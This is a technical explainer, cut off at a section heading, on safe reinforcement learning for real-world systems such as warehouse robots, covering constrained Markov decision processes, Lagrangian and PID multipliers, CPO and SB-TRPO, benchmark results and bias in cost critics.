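# Scaling safe reinforcement learning to real-world systems

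## Safe reinforcement learning and the move from simulator to real system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. It has produced controllers for complicated robots and programs that beat the best human players at Go. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on the harm the controller may do, for uses such as driving, surgery and power grids. Most of the work so far has taken place in simulators. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) observed that uptake on real problems had been much slower, and attributed this largely to the gap between experimental set-ups and the poorly defined conditions of working systems.

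### How a robot learns a task

Reinforcement learning could train a wheeled robot to carry boxes from shelves to a packing station in a warehouse where people also work. Several times a second, a computer reads the robot's sensors and sets the speed of its wheels. The robot's situation (its position, its speed, the objects around it) is the state, s, and the wheel command is the action, a. After each action, the computer receives a reward, r, a number that measures progress on the task, such as one point for a delivered box and a small fraction of a point for moving closer to the station. The policy, π, is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the system observes. Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random and adjusts it over many attempts, called episodes, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Each episode runs from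 a starting position to a fixed end.

The benefit of a good action often comes later. A robot may have to back away from the packing station to get round a shelf before it can reach the station, so the algorithm maximises a sum of rewards over time rather than just the next reward. The discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from a given state and action. The policy can then shift towards actions with a high predicted total without waiting for the outcome of each one. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same letters, with V and Q for the value functions that critics estimate.

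### Putting a limit on harm

This scheme doesn't stop the robot from clipping a worker's ankle if the shorter route earns more reward. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward each time the robot collides with something, but would have to guess how large the penalty should be. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the best strategy. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate at the start and let the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets that rate.

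*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the technical paper behind that release, gives two reasons for preferring a limit to a fixed penalty. First, a designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty leaves the behaviour unsafe, and too large a one may prevent the system from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty that works for the finished policy does not keep the system safe while it is still learning.

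The standard model for this idea is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In symbols, the task is to find the policy π that will

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where

J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] and J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on are the matching costs. Costs are numbers, separate from the reward, that the system receives when something unsafe happens. E is the expected value, an average over starting positions, any randomness in the policy's choices and chance events in the surroundings. J_R is therefore the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost. A person has to choose the cost limit, d, which is the largest expected total cost allowed for the policy. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict the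 next state. A system can have several costs, each with its own limit. An algorithm can train a cost critic to predict future cost, as an ordinary critic predicts future reward.

Because the formula limits expected cost, it constrains only the average across episodes. If the limit is 25, a robot meets it over 40 episodes whether every episode contains 25 unsafe steps or 39 contain none and the last contains 1,000. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that an expected-cost limit therefore treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike. They propose a measure for training that gauges severity by the number of consecutive unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues point out that the CMDP framework also allows limits on the probability that total cost exceeds some threshold, on the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, or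 on the expected cost in each separate state. In their own experiments, though, they limited the expected total.

A deeper objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a careless one will produce an unsafe system just as a careless reward will. Ray and colleagues accept that constraints do not remove this problem. They reply that developers can learn costs from human data, as they can rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a person" should carry over from one job to the next more easily than a description of the job. The second claim is a conjecture, but a sensible one for a warehouse, where tasks change more often than safety rules do.

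### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Safe reinforcement learning methods differ in whether they keep the system within its limits throughout training or only once the policy is finished. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues group earlier work by this distinction. Some algorithms violate the constraints during training but produce a final policy that satisfies them. Others add a layer that corrects actions during training, and in some cases have learned a task without any violations. In a simulator, it is usually enough for the final policy to satisfy the constraints. On a real robot, violations during training matter too, because every exploratory action happens on the machine itself, near any people present.

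Ray and colleagues measure harm during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost in a training run divided by the number of steps. Their episodes last 1,000 steps and have a cost limit of 25, so a run that stays at the limit on average has a cost rate of 0.025. The simpler robots in their experiments trained for 10 million steps, so at that rate a run could contain 250,000 unsafe steps and still count as approximately safe throughout. A stricter limit alone would not solve the problem, because standard algorithms that keep no memory of past experience and build no model of their surroundings must, as the same paper notes, keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

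### Safety-Gymnasium

Researchers usually compare methods on *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a free software suite built as a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. It keeps three simulated robots from the older suite: Point, which moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and one for driving; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs with three controls in each. The newer suite adds a racing car and a four-legged "ant". In the main navigation tasks, the robot moves to a series of goals, presses the right buttons or pushes a box to a target. Other tasks reward running fast under a speed limit or circling inside a boundary. In one set, two robotic hands pass a ball while a finger joint that can bend 20 degrees either way must stay within 10 degrees.

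The dangers are deliberately simple. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter, vases are fragile objects, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation describes the navigation task closest to the warehouse. At the first level of difficulty, the robot must avoid eight hazards, and at the second, ten hazards and ten vases. At each step, the robot receives a reward proportional to how much closer it has moved to the goal, with a bonus on arrival.

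In the original Safety Gym experiments, each step with an unsafe interaction had a cost of 1 and every other step had a cost of 0. The limit was 25 for the undiscounted total over an episode, so a policy at the limit could have unsafe interactions in 2.5% of its steps. Ji and colleagues kept this limit in their comparison of algorithms, and it has become customary, but it does not come from any safety standard. Safety Gym left the choice of threshold to the human designer.

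Meeting even this generous limit can sharply reduce reward. Ji and colleagues compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that ignores cost, with a version that adjusts a penalty during training to hold the limit. On the easier goal task with the Car robot, plain PPO earned a reward of 32.57 per episode at a cost of 58.91, while the constrained version earned 14.57 at a cost of 9.84. On the harder level, plain PPO earned 31.59 at a cost of 215.74. The constrained version met the limit there with a cost of 16.81, but it did almost none of the task and earned a reward of only 0.59.

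### What the simulator supplies

The results above depend on features of simulators that a warehouse lacks. In Safety-Gymnasium's published sample code, one command puts the robot back at the start, and one setting runs eight copies of the world at once. When a real robot tips over, somebody has to pick it up, and often there is only one robot. Failures in the simulator are also harmless, whereas Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that almost all physical systems can destroy or degrade themselves and their surroundings.

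A simulator returns the exact cost c at every step, along with the reward. This is easy to overlook because the formula takes c as given. A warehouse has no instrument that detects near misses and assigns them a cost. In a working plant, the operators may never have written down the safety rules, and violations are so rare in past records that an algorithm has little to learn from.

The simulator also gives the policy information that a real robot's sensors would not provide directly. On the constrained goal tasks, the policy receives 16 distance readings for the goal, 16 for hazards and 16 for vases, all computed from the known position of every object. A real laser scanner returns only distances, and other software has to identify which of the shapes is a person. Some conditions, such as wear on a motor or build-up inside a pipe, don't show up in the sensor readings at all.

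Those hidden changes also alter how the system responds. A simulated wheel keeps the same grip throughout training, while a real pump loses efficiency and two real robots of the same model behave differently. Some test suites reproduce part of this. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets users disturb the control inputs, measurements and inertial properties of a simulated robot, and repeat the same disturbance to compare methods fairly.

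Finally, a simulation can run as fast as the computer allows. A real robot that makes ten decisions a second would need about twelve days of uninterrupted driving to complete ten million steps. An industrial process with one decision an hour would need more than 1,100 years.

Many systems have no good simulator. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues name data-centre cooling plants and the handling of soft objects as too complex to model properly. Where a simulator does exist, engineers still face the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator's behaviour and the real system's.

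### Nine challenges

The 2019 paper listed these differences, and later work still uses the list as a reference. For most of them, it also proposed a way to measure progress.

| Challenge | Example | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records of an earlier controller | Logs of the system that the new policy will replace | Performance of the first policy learned from the logs |
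| Learning on the real system from few samples | Drug therapies, where results can take months | Amount of data needed to reach a minimum performance |
| Many continuous inputs and outputs | Sensors and actuators that cool a data centre | Number of actions, and how closely they relate to one another |
| Safety constraints | Limits on temperature, contact force or battery level | Count of violations for each constraint |
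| Hidden or changing conditions | Worn joints, clogged pipes | Average and worst performance across altered test environments |
| Unclear or competing objectives | Speed against energy use | A separate score for each objective, and for the worst cases |
| Explanations for operators | A policy with an unexpected way of running a plant | Tests of how well people understand the policy |
| Decisions in real time | Milliseconds for a robot, minutes for a building | None beyond running the simulation at real speed |
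| Delays | Slow brakes on a robot vehicle | Loss of reward as the delay grows |

Safety has one row in the table, but most of the challenges in the other rows make a cost limit harder to keep. The warehouse robot with slow brakes has to react to a person earlier, and a worn wheel lengthens the stopping distance by an amount the policy cannot observe. If the old controller seldom hit anything, its records contain few examples of what to avoid. Progress on each challenge separately may therefore be weak evidence of how well a system will handle all of them together.

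Some evidence supports this worry. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built eight of the nine challenges into simulated control tasks (they left out explanations) and tested two of the strongest algorithms of the time. They first tuned both algorithms to perform at their best with no challenge present. Both failed quickly when several challenges were combined in one environment, even though each disturbance was mild.

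### Benchmarks that look more like work

Five years later, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) at the Politecnico di Milano tried to start from real jobs instead. *Gym4ReaL* offers six simulated environments: a dam, a lift, a small electricity grid with a battery, a robot arm that picks small parts, a currency-trading desk and a town's water network. Several use historical data, such as energy prices or water demand. The dam controller sets the release of water once a day over a one-year episode. It receives the current water level and recent demand, but no information about future rain.

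Ordinary reinforcement learning did fairly well against simple hand-written rules. PPO met the dam's daily demand better than four such rules over 13 test years and avoided overflows much more effectively. On the electricity grid it made more profit than the rules, but its profit varied widely between episodes. In currency trading, neither of the two algorithms tested consistently beat taking one position and holding it. Currency trading is also the only one of the six environments that the suite's summary marks as both partly hidden from the controller and changing over time, the two conditions that are hardest to avoid at a real site. One result in six is thin evidence, but it agrees with the 2020 experiments.

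A more basic limitation of Gym4ReaL as a test of safety is that it has no separate cost or cost limit. Its reward combines a penalty for overflow at the dam with credit for meeting demand, so a controller can in principle make up for a flood with enough well-supplied days. The CMDP was meant to replace this arrangement. Safety-Gymnasium has a separate cost, but its simulated world is more idealised than Gym4ReaL's. Safety-Gymnasium and Gym4ReaL both warn that good results on their tasks may not carry over to real systems.

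### What scaling means

Scaling safe reinforcement learning means coping with four changes that tend to occur together, whereas in much of machine learning scaling means larger networks and more data.

Safe reinforcement learning can become harder as systems get larger. In experiments by Ray and colleagues, constrained PPO kept 35% of the unconstrained algorithm's reward on the two-control Point robot and 37% on Car, but none on Doggo, which has twelve controls. Unconstrained PPO had learned to walk and reach goals with Doggo, so the difficulty was learning to walk and stay safe at the same time.

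Data are scarcer on a real system than in a simulator. The simulated robot Doggo trained for 100 million steps. At ten decisions a second, that would take nearly four months of continuous movement, and no warehouse operator would make its aisles available for that long.

Real systems need tighter limits on harm than benchmarks do. The customary benchmark rate of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is unacceptable when the hazards are people. Real systems also run for longer. A benchmark episode ends after 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes at ten decisions a second, while a robot working at that speed makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift. At the benchmark rate, it would spend twelve minutes of every shift doing something unsafe.

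## Training a policy under a cost limit

Most methods for keeping a policy under a cost limit either penalize the policy for each unit of cost and adjust the penalty during training, or restrict how the policy may change at each update. Both kinds are designed for a limit on average cost, J_C ≤ d, and have difficulty when no violations are acceptable.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method folds the limit into a single score,

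J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

and trains the policy to maximise it. The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and adjusts it to raise the score, with λ held still. It then compares the average cost of the batch with the limit and changes λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

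where η is a small step size. Suppose λ is 0.5, η is 0.01, the limit is 25 and the last batch had an average cost of 40. The excess is 15, so λ rises by 0.15 to 0.65. An action that brings one extra point of reward and two units of cost broke even at the old price. At the new one it loses 0.3 points, so the next update makes it less likely. If the average cost later falls to 10, the same rule takes the 0.15 off again. The max keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the policy for doing harm.

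The method is popular because it changes only the score and so works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. It also has proofs of convergence, but they assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the policy may therefore break the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

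### Oscillation and the PID correction

The plain rule also tends to overshoot. Suppose the average cost in four successive batches is 40, 35, 30 and 25. Starting from 0.5, λ rises to 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80, then stays at 0.80 when the cost reaches the limit of 25. λ is now at its highest, although the policy no longer needs correcting, so the cost keeps falling well below the limit and the policy gives up reward unnecessarily. λ starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit, and by the time λ is low enough, the cost may be climbing past the limit again.

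Control engineers would recognise this as integral control, in which the correction is a running total of past errors. Stooke and colleagues found the typical pattern when they trained the four-legged Doggo to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. Cost and λ rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They replaced the rule with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard device for holding an oven or a motor at a set point:

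λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·I + K_D·D).

Here e is the current excess, J_C − d, I is the running total of past excesses (never below zero), and D is the rise in cost since the last update, set to zero if the cost fell. The K's are gains, fixed numbers that set the strength of each term. The proportional term adds pressure as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes it once the cost returns to the limit, which damps the oscillations. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit, although according to their analysis it can also cause instability. On the button task, the PID version damped the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit.

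### How much the multiplier matters

A PID controller requires the designer to choose three gains instead of one step size. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four involving navigation and four involving running under a speed limit. They first trained policies with λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10 to map how much reward was available at each level of cost. They then compared the best fixed λ for a given limit with the plain rule and with a PID controller. They trained each setting with ten random seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

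None of the three methods was consistently best. When the Point robot had to reach goals under a cost limit of 10, the plain rule met the limit with a cost of 9.06 and earned a reward of 6.62. PID earned a reward of 22.34, but its cost was 27.47, nearly three times the limit. When the limit was 25, all three methods exceeded it on this task. On the box-pushing task with the same limit, only PID met it, and PID also earned the highest reward.

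The same limit can be severe in one task and mild in another. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the plain rule's reward on the goal task from 22.83 to 6.62, but hardly changed it on a task that involves circling inside a boundary (41.80 and 42.43). Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method at several limits. Their results also varied widely between seeds, so a method that met the limit on average could still break it in individual runs.

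The study tested only one set of PID gains, with the derivative term switched off, so its results are weak evidence of what a well-tuned controller could achieve. Having to tune the gains is still a drawback, because each attempt on a physical robot takes up machine time and adds violations of the cost limit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, tried to make the multiplier less dependent on hand-set gains. Their rule comes from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a branch of control engineering. It continuously estimates the combined effect on the cost of everything other than λ, such as noise and changes in the policy, and compensates for it. It also starts with a target equal to the policy's current cost and gradually lowers it to the limit, so that λ does not jump early in training. With PPO on a racing-car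 goal task, violations took up 81% of training under the plain rule, 72% under PID and 47% under ADRC. Even 47% is high for a machine that has to learn among people. With another algorithm, TD3, the figures were 75%, 73% and 71%, so the benefit depends heavily on the underlying algorithm.

### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) introduces CPO, a method designed to keep every policy produced during training close to the cost limit. CPO builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which restricts how far the policy can move in one update. TRPO measures this distance by the KL divergence, which grows as the probabilities of the policy's actions change. The policies within a distance δ of the current one form the trust region. CPO uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of the policies in this region, then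 picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most d.

The predictions are approximate, so the new policy can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the excess:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)².

In this formula, ε is the largest change in predicted future cost, across all states, caused by the new policy's choice of action. The bound is loose when γ is close to 1. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, both common settings, the added term is about 1,400ε. If an unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε exceeds about 0.07. In the original Safety Gym experiments, simpler Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

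When the current policy exceeds the cost limit and no policy in the trust region satisfies it, CPO switches to a recovery phase, in which it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. In a warehouse version of that example, a robot at the entrance to an aisle can go in or stay out. Inside, it can drive carefully and deliver a box, or drive carelessly and risk hitting someone. The best policy goes in and drives carefully, which incurs no cost.

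An untrained policy sometimes enters the aisle and sometimes drives carelessly. It can reduce the cost by learning to drive carefully or by staying out, but as long as any chance of careless driving remains, entering more often increases the cost. CPO therefore never raises the probability of entering above its initial value, and the resulting policy is safe mainly because it stays out of the aisle. If the robot entered half the time at the start, it can never earn more than half of the best possible reward, however long it trains.

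Two earlier methods tried to make bringing a policy back within the cost limit less wasteful. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes PCPO, which first takes a step that improves reward without regard to cost, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) changes the recovery phase to look for the lowest-cost policy among those within reach that meet the limit and preserve the reward. If there are none, it looks for the policy within the limit that gives up the least reward.

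### What an average hides

Under a limit on average cost, the multiplier λ can also fall despite serious failures. If the warehouse robot completes 90 episodes at a cost of 0 and 10 at a cost of 200, the average cost is 20, which is within a limit of 25. The Lagrangian rule then lowers λ, which reduces the penalty for harm, although one episode in ten went badly wrong. The safety probability, the share of episodes with no violation, is 90%.

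A method can lower the average cost while making the worst episodes worse. *Saute RL* (2022) reports both the average and the spread of costs on a goal task with the Car robot. With no constraint, the average cost was 19.88, and the worst 1% of episodes cost at least 68. A PID-Lagrangian method lowered the average to 13.72 but raised the threshold for the worst 1% to 83. CPO lowered the average to 16.75 and raised the threshold to 73. Sauté RL adds the remaining cost allowance to the policy's observations and replaces the reward with a penalty once the allowance runs out. Its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost. Its task score on this task was only slightly lower, at 2.81 against 2.91 for CPO and PID.

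A strict enough limit on average cost does restrict the chance of any violation. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the probability of at least one violation in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to construct a cost for which limiting the average keeps the probability of violation within a chosen bound. Keeping that probability to 1% this way would require a limit of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, 2,500 times stricter than the customary 25.

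Discounting makes the problem worse because it lets a policy postpone harm instead of avoiding it. At γ = 0.99, a violation at the end of a 1,000-step episode counts for about 0.004% as much as one at the start. The paper includes a correction that restores an exact guarantee, but for an episode of this length it reduces the limit by a further factor of about 2,300, to practically zero.

### A multiplier for every state

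Designers can also set a limit for each step or each state. With per-step limits, a low cost at one step cannot make up for an excess at another (*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, 2026). That paper still allows violations during learning but tries to bound their total size.

A single multiplier fits such limits badly because it applies the same penalty weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that the policy then becomes too cautious in safe places and stays unsafe in dangerous ones. A neural network can instead take in the state and return a λ for it. This λ could be high beside a person and close to zero in an empty aisle.

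Earlier networks of this kind oscillated even more than single multipliers. A neural network generalises, so raising λ at a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby. Once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, it appears less often in the training data, so the network can unlearn the penalty even though the hazard remains.

The remedy, ALaM, adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the predicted violation and takes effect immediately, before λ has adjusted. It also trains the network by supervised learning. For each state, the algorithm calculates a target value for λ, max(0, λ + ρF), where F is the predicted future cost from that state and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. It then fits the network to these targets.

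On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, ALaM had the best overall combination of reward and cost among the methods tested, and its training was visibly steadier. The network learned to assign high λ to a larger area around each obstacle as the robot's speed increased, which makes sense because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. The experiments allowed a predicted cost of 0.1 per state instead of zero, because a limit of zero made the policies too cautious. F comes from a cost critic, so any bias in that critic carries over into λ.

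A method that aims for safety at every step may do poorly on a benchmark that scores totals. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on a button-pressing task, one version of its method with a fixed multiplier either failed to meet the customary limit of 25 or lost most of its reward. The paper attributes this to the difference between a survival constraint and a cost budget. This explanation is convenient for the method's developers, but it is also a reason to report safety probability alongside average cost.

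### SB-TRPO and the zero limit

Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and dropped CPO's recovery phase. Their method, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), first estimates the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can reach. It then requires the update to achieve a fixed fraction of that reduction, β, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) − β(J_C(π_k) − c*) and a distance of at most δ from π_k,

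where π_k is the current policy and c* is the lowest cost within reach. Suppose the current cost is 20 and the lowest within reach is 16. With β = 0.75, the value in the main experiments, the cost has to fall by at least 3, to 17. Setting β to 1 would demand the full 4 and turn the method back into CPO.

In practice, the algorithm calculates the step that most increases reward and the step that most reduces cost, then blends them. For example, if the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 4, a blend of 20% reward step and 80% cost step would lower it by 3. A final check shortens the blended step if, according to the data, it moves the policy too far or raises the predicted cost.

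For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues proved that the idealised update converges to zero cost, where zero is possible, and to the best reward available at that cost. The proof requires β below 1, the condition that avoids the trap in the aisle example. It does not cover neural networks trained on sampled data. For neural networks, assuming exact gradients, they proved only that a small enough step reduces cost and does not reduce reward when the two aims are compatible.

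SB-TRPO was compared with ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the navigation tasks set to the harder level. Four of the ten were Lagrangian: PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and a PID version of PPO. The others were CPO and its relatives PCPO and C-TRPO; CUP and FOCOPS, which also use projections; and P3O, which raises its penalty steadily to a fixed maximum. All ten had a cost limit of zero. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five seeds. The table gives the safety probability, followed by the "safe reward", which is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

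| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.99 / 7.5 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 11 | 0.94 / 7.1 |
| Point Push | 0.79 / 0.33 | 0.77 / −1.2 | 0.78 / −0.49 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Car Push | 0.71 / 0.38 | 0.93 / −1.3 | 0.89 / −0.19 | 0.76 / 0.29 |
| Point Goal | 0.68 / 1.6 | 0.86 / −1.3 | 0.79 / 0.09 | 0.64 / −0.02 |
| Car Goal | 0.66 / 1.4 | 0.82 / −0.73 | 0.75 / 0.23 | 0.52 / 0.36 |
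| Hopper Velocity | 1.0 / 860 | 1.0 / 880 | 0.60 / 72 | 0.98 / 110 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.98 / 48 | 0.99 / −3.8 | 0.33 / 1.3 | 0.88 / 94 |

CPO behaved much as the aisle example predicts. It was safer than SB-TRPO on three of the four Push and Goal tasks, but its reward was negative on all four. On Car Goal, the videos show it keeping away from the area where the goal and the hazards are. SB-TRPO made some progress on every task and was almost perfectly safe on Car Circle and the two speed-limit tasks. However, CPO matched SB-TRPO on Hopper, and P3O earned about twice SB-TRPO's reward on Swimmer but was somewhat less safe.

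On the Push and Goal tasks, SB-TRPO's safety probability was only 0.66 to 0.79. About one episode in three on Car Goal contained a violation, and those unsafe episodes had an average cost of more than 50. The average cost over all Car Goal episodes was 18, so the policy would still have met the customary limit of 25. Its ordinary reward on Car Goal was only 2.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 31.59 on the same task in the comparison by Ji and colleagues. The two experiments used different settings, but a gap that large means SB-TRPO completed only a small part of the task.

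A limit of zero also puts the Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage. The measured cost can't fall below zero, so λ can only go up, and the outcome depends heavily on λ's starting value and step size. Wagner and colleagues kept the default settings for the ten methods but chose β after a light search on the benchmark. They repeated part of the comparison with a limit of 15 for four of the older methods. On Swimmer, the safety probability of all four fell to almost zero, and they earned almost no safe reward. On Point Goal, however, RCPO reached a safety probability of 0.71 with a safe reward of 1.0, and C-TRPO reached 0.66 with 1.2. These are close to SB-TRPO's 0.68 and 1.6, so part of its lead on that task came from holding the other methods to a limit of zero.

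Wagner and colleagues object that a positive limit of this kind is an algorithm setting treated as a safety requirement. They estimate the amount of violation needed for learning at about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push and well below 1 on the speed-limit and circling tasks, and these amounts are unrelated to how much harm is acceptable.

They attribute the remaining violations partly to two difficulties that all the methods share. In the Push and Goal tasks, only contact with a hazard has a cost, so a near miss is recorded the same way as staying far away, and most updates contain little information about danger. Each update also estimates the direction of improvement from a limited sample of episodes, so the estimate is noisy. The main runs used no critics, so bias in a learned cost critic cannot have caused the violations. They recommend adding safeguards during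 deployment, such as a safety filter that checks each action.

SB-TRPO's main version also saves computing time by working directly from the recorded rewards and costs of its episodes, without critics. On Point Goal, a version with critics took 31 times as long per update, and CPO took 25 times as long. At the same β, the version with critics earned more reward but was less safe, and raising β to 0.8 made their results roughly similar. Even without critics, the robot still needs 20 million steps of experience.

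### Where an average is the right measure

Cost limits can cover more than collisions. Stooke and colleagues give wear on a robot's parts as a reason to limit cumulative cost, and Wagner and colleagues accept that average limits suit wear and resource consumption. An average limit clearly suits an electricity bill, because cheap trips offset expensive ones. If 90 trips use no energy above the budgeted amount and 10 trips each use 200 units above it, the operator pays for an average of 20 extra units per trip.

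The argument is weaker for Wagner and colleagues' example of a robot that has to finish its mission before the battery runs out. If the robot uses too much charge on one trip, it stops in the aisle, however little it used on earlier trips, so battery capacity has to be treated as a limit on each trip rather than on the total, as the energy bill is. Wear can also be gradual or sudden. A tyre wears down a little with every metre, so average wear predicts when it will need replacing, but a single overload can break a gear. The total for gradual wear should be undiscounted, because discounting at γ = 0.99 puts about 90% of the weight on the first 230 steps of an episode.

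The warehouse robot can therefore have a limit on average energy use and a limit of zero on contact with people. For the energy limit, the operator can see how much more work the robot would do with each extra unit of energy by using the kind of map that Spoor and colleagues drew.

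## Errors in learned estimates of future harm

Most algorithms use a cost critic to stay within a cost limit, but the critic tends to predict costs that are too low. A policy trained to reduce predicted cost moves towards safe actions and also towards those that only look safe because the critic underestimates their cost.

### Bootstrapping

A critic could learn by waiting for each episode to end and adding up the costs. Most algorithms use bootstrapping instead, in which the critic's own prediction for the next state forms part of its training target:

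target = c + γQ_C(s′, a′).

Here c is the cost of the current step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's action there, and Q_C is the critic's prediction of the discounted cost from that point on. Suppose the warehouse robot turns into an aisle without touching anything, so c = 0, and the critic predicts a cost of 4 from the new position. At γ = 0.99, the target is 3.96. If the critic's prediction before the turn was 3, training raises it towards 3.96.

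Bootstrapping lets the critic learn from every step without waiting for the outcome, but an error in one state's prediction passes into the targets for all the states that lead to it.

### Why the errors lean downwards

Suppose the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the true future harm is 10 either way. The critic's estimate for each side is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability, so each estimate is right on average. The robot takes the side with the lower estimate. The lower estimate is 12 only when both are 12, which happens a quarter of the time, and 8 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 8 = 9, which is less than the true harm of 10.

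Bootstrapping makes this small bias grow. Suppose the robot faces the same choice at every step, each step costs 1, and γ is 0.9, so the true total cost is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The first target is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. If the critic learns 9.1 with fresh errors of 2 either way, the lower estimate is 8.1 on average, and the next target is 8.29. Each refit turns an average error of b into 0.9(b − 1), which settles at b = −9, so the critic ends up predicting a total cost of 1 instead of 10.

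This idealised case assumes that both actions cost the same in every state, that the errors are independent and never shrink with more data, and that the policy selects actions by cost alone. It also allows negative predictions, which make no sense for a cost. If the critic replaced negative predictions with zero, its predictions would settle at about 1.9. In practice, one action is often much more dangerous than the other, and an error of 2 would then rarely change which one is chosen. Real policies also depend on reward, and they change in small steps.

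The same mechanism inflates predictions of reward, but those errors do less damage. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that inaccurate reward estimates can still improve a policy if they rank the actions correctly. The size of a cost estimate matters because the algorithm has to compare it with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 30 and the critic predicts 22, an algorithm that relies on the critic will lower the Lagrange multiplier when it should raise it.

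### How the bias shows up in training

Off-policy training reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. This reduces the need for new data, but the current policy may favour actions that are rare in the stored experience, and the critic's errors are larger for those actions. Wu and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular off-policy algorithm, and compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. On both example tasks, the predictions were far too low and the policy did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

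A year later, *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reported the same bias in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, which learn from fresh data. Both methods consistently underestimated cost during training in several environments, compared with true costs estimated by averaging over 1,000 episodes. Old data therefore cannot be the only cause of the bias.

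This check would be hard to repeat on a real robot. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take about 28 hours, and the next update changes the policy again.

Gao and colleagues consider underestimation a key factor in violations during training. It is not the only one, since SB-TRPO's policies still had violations in runs without critics.

### A memory of unsafe states

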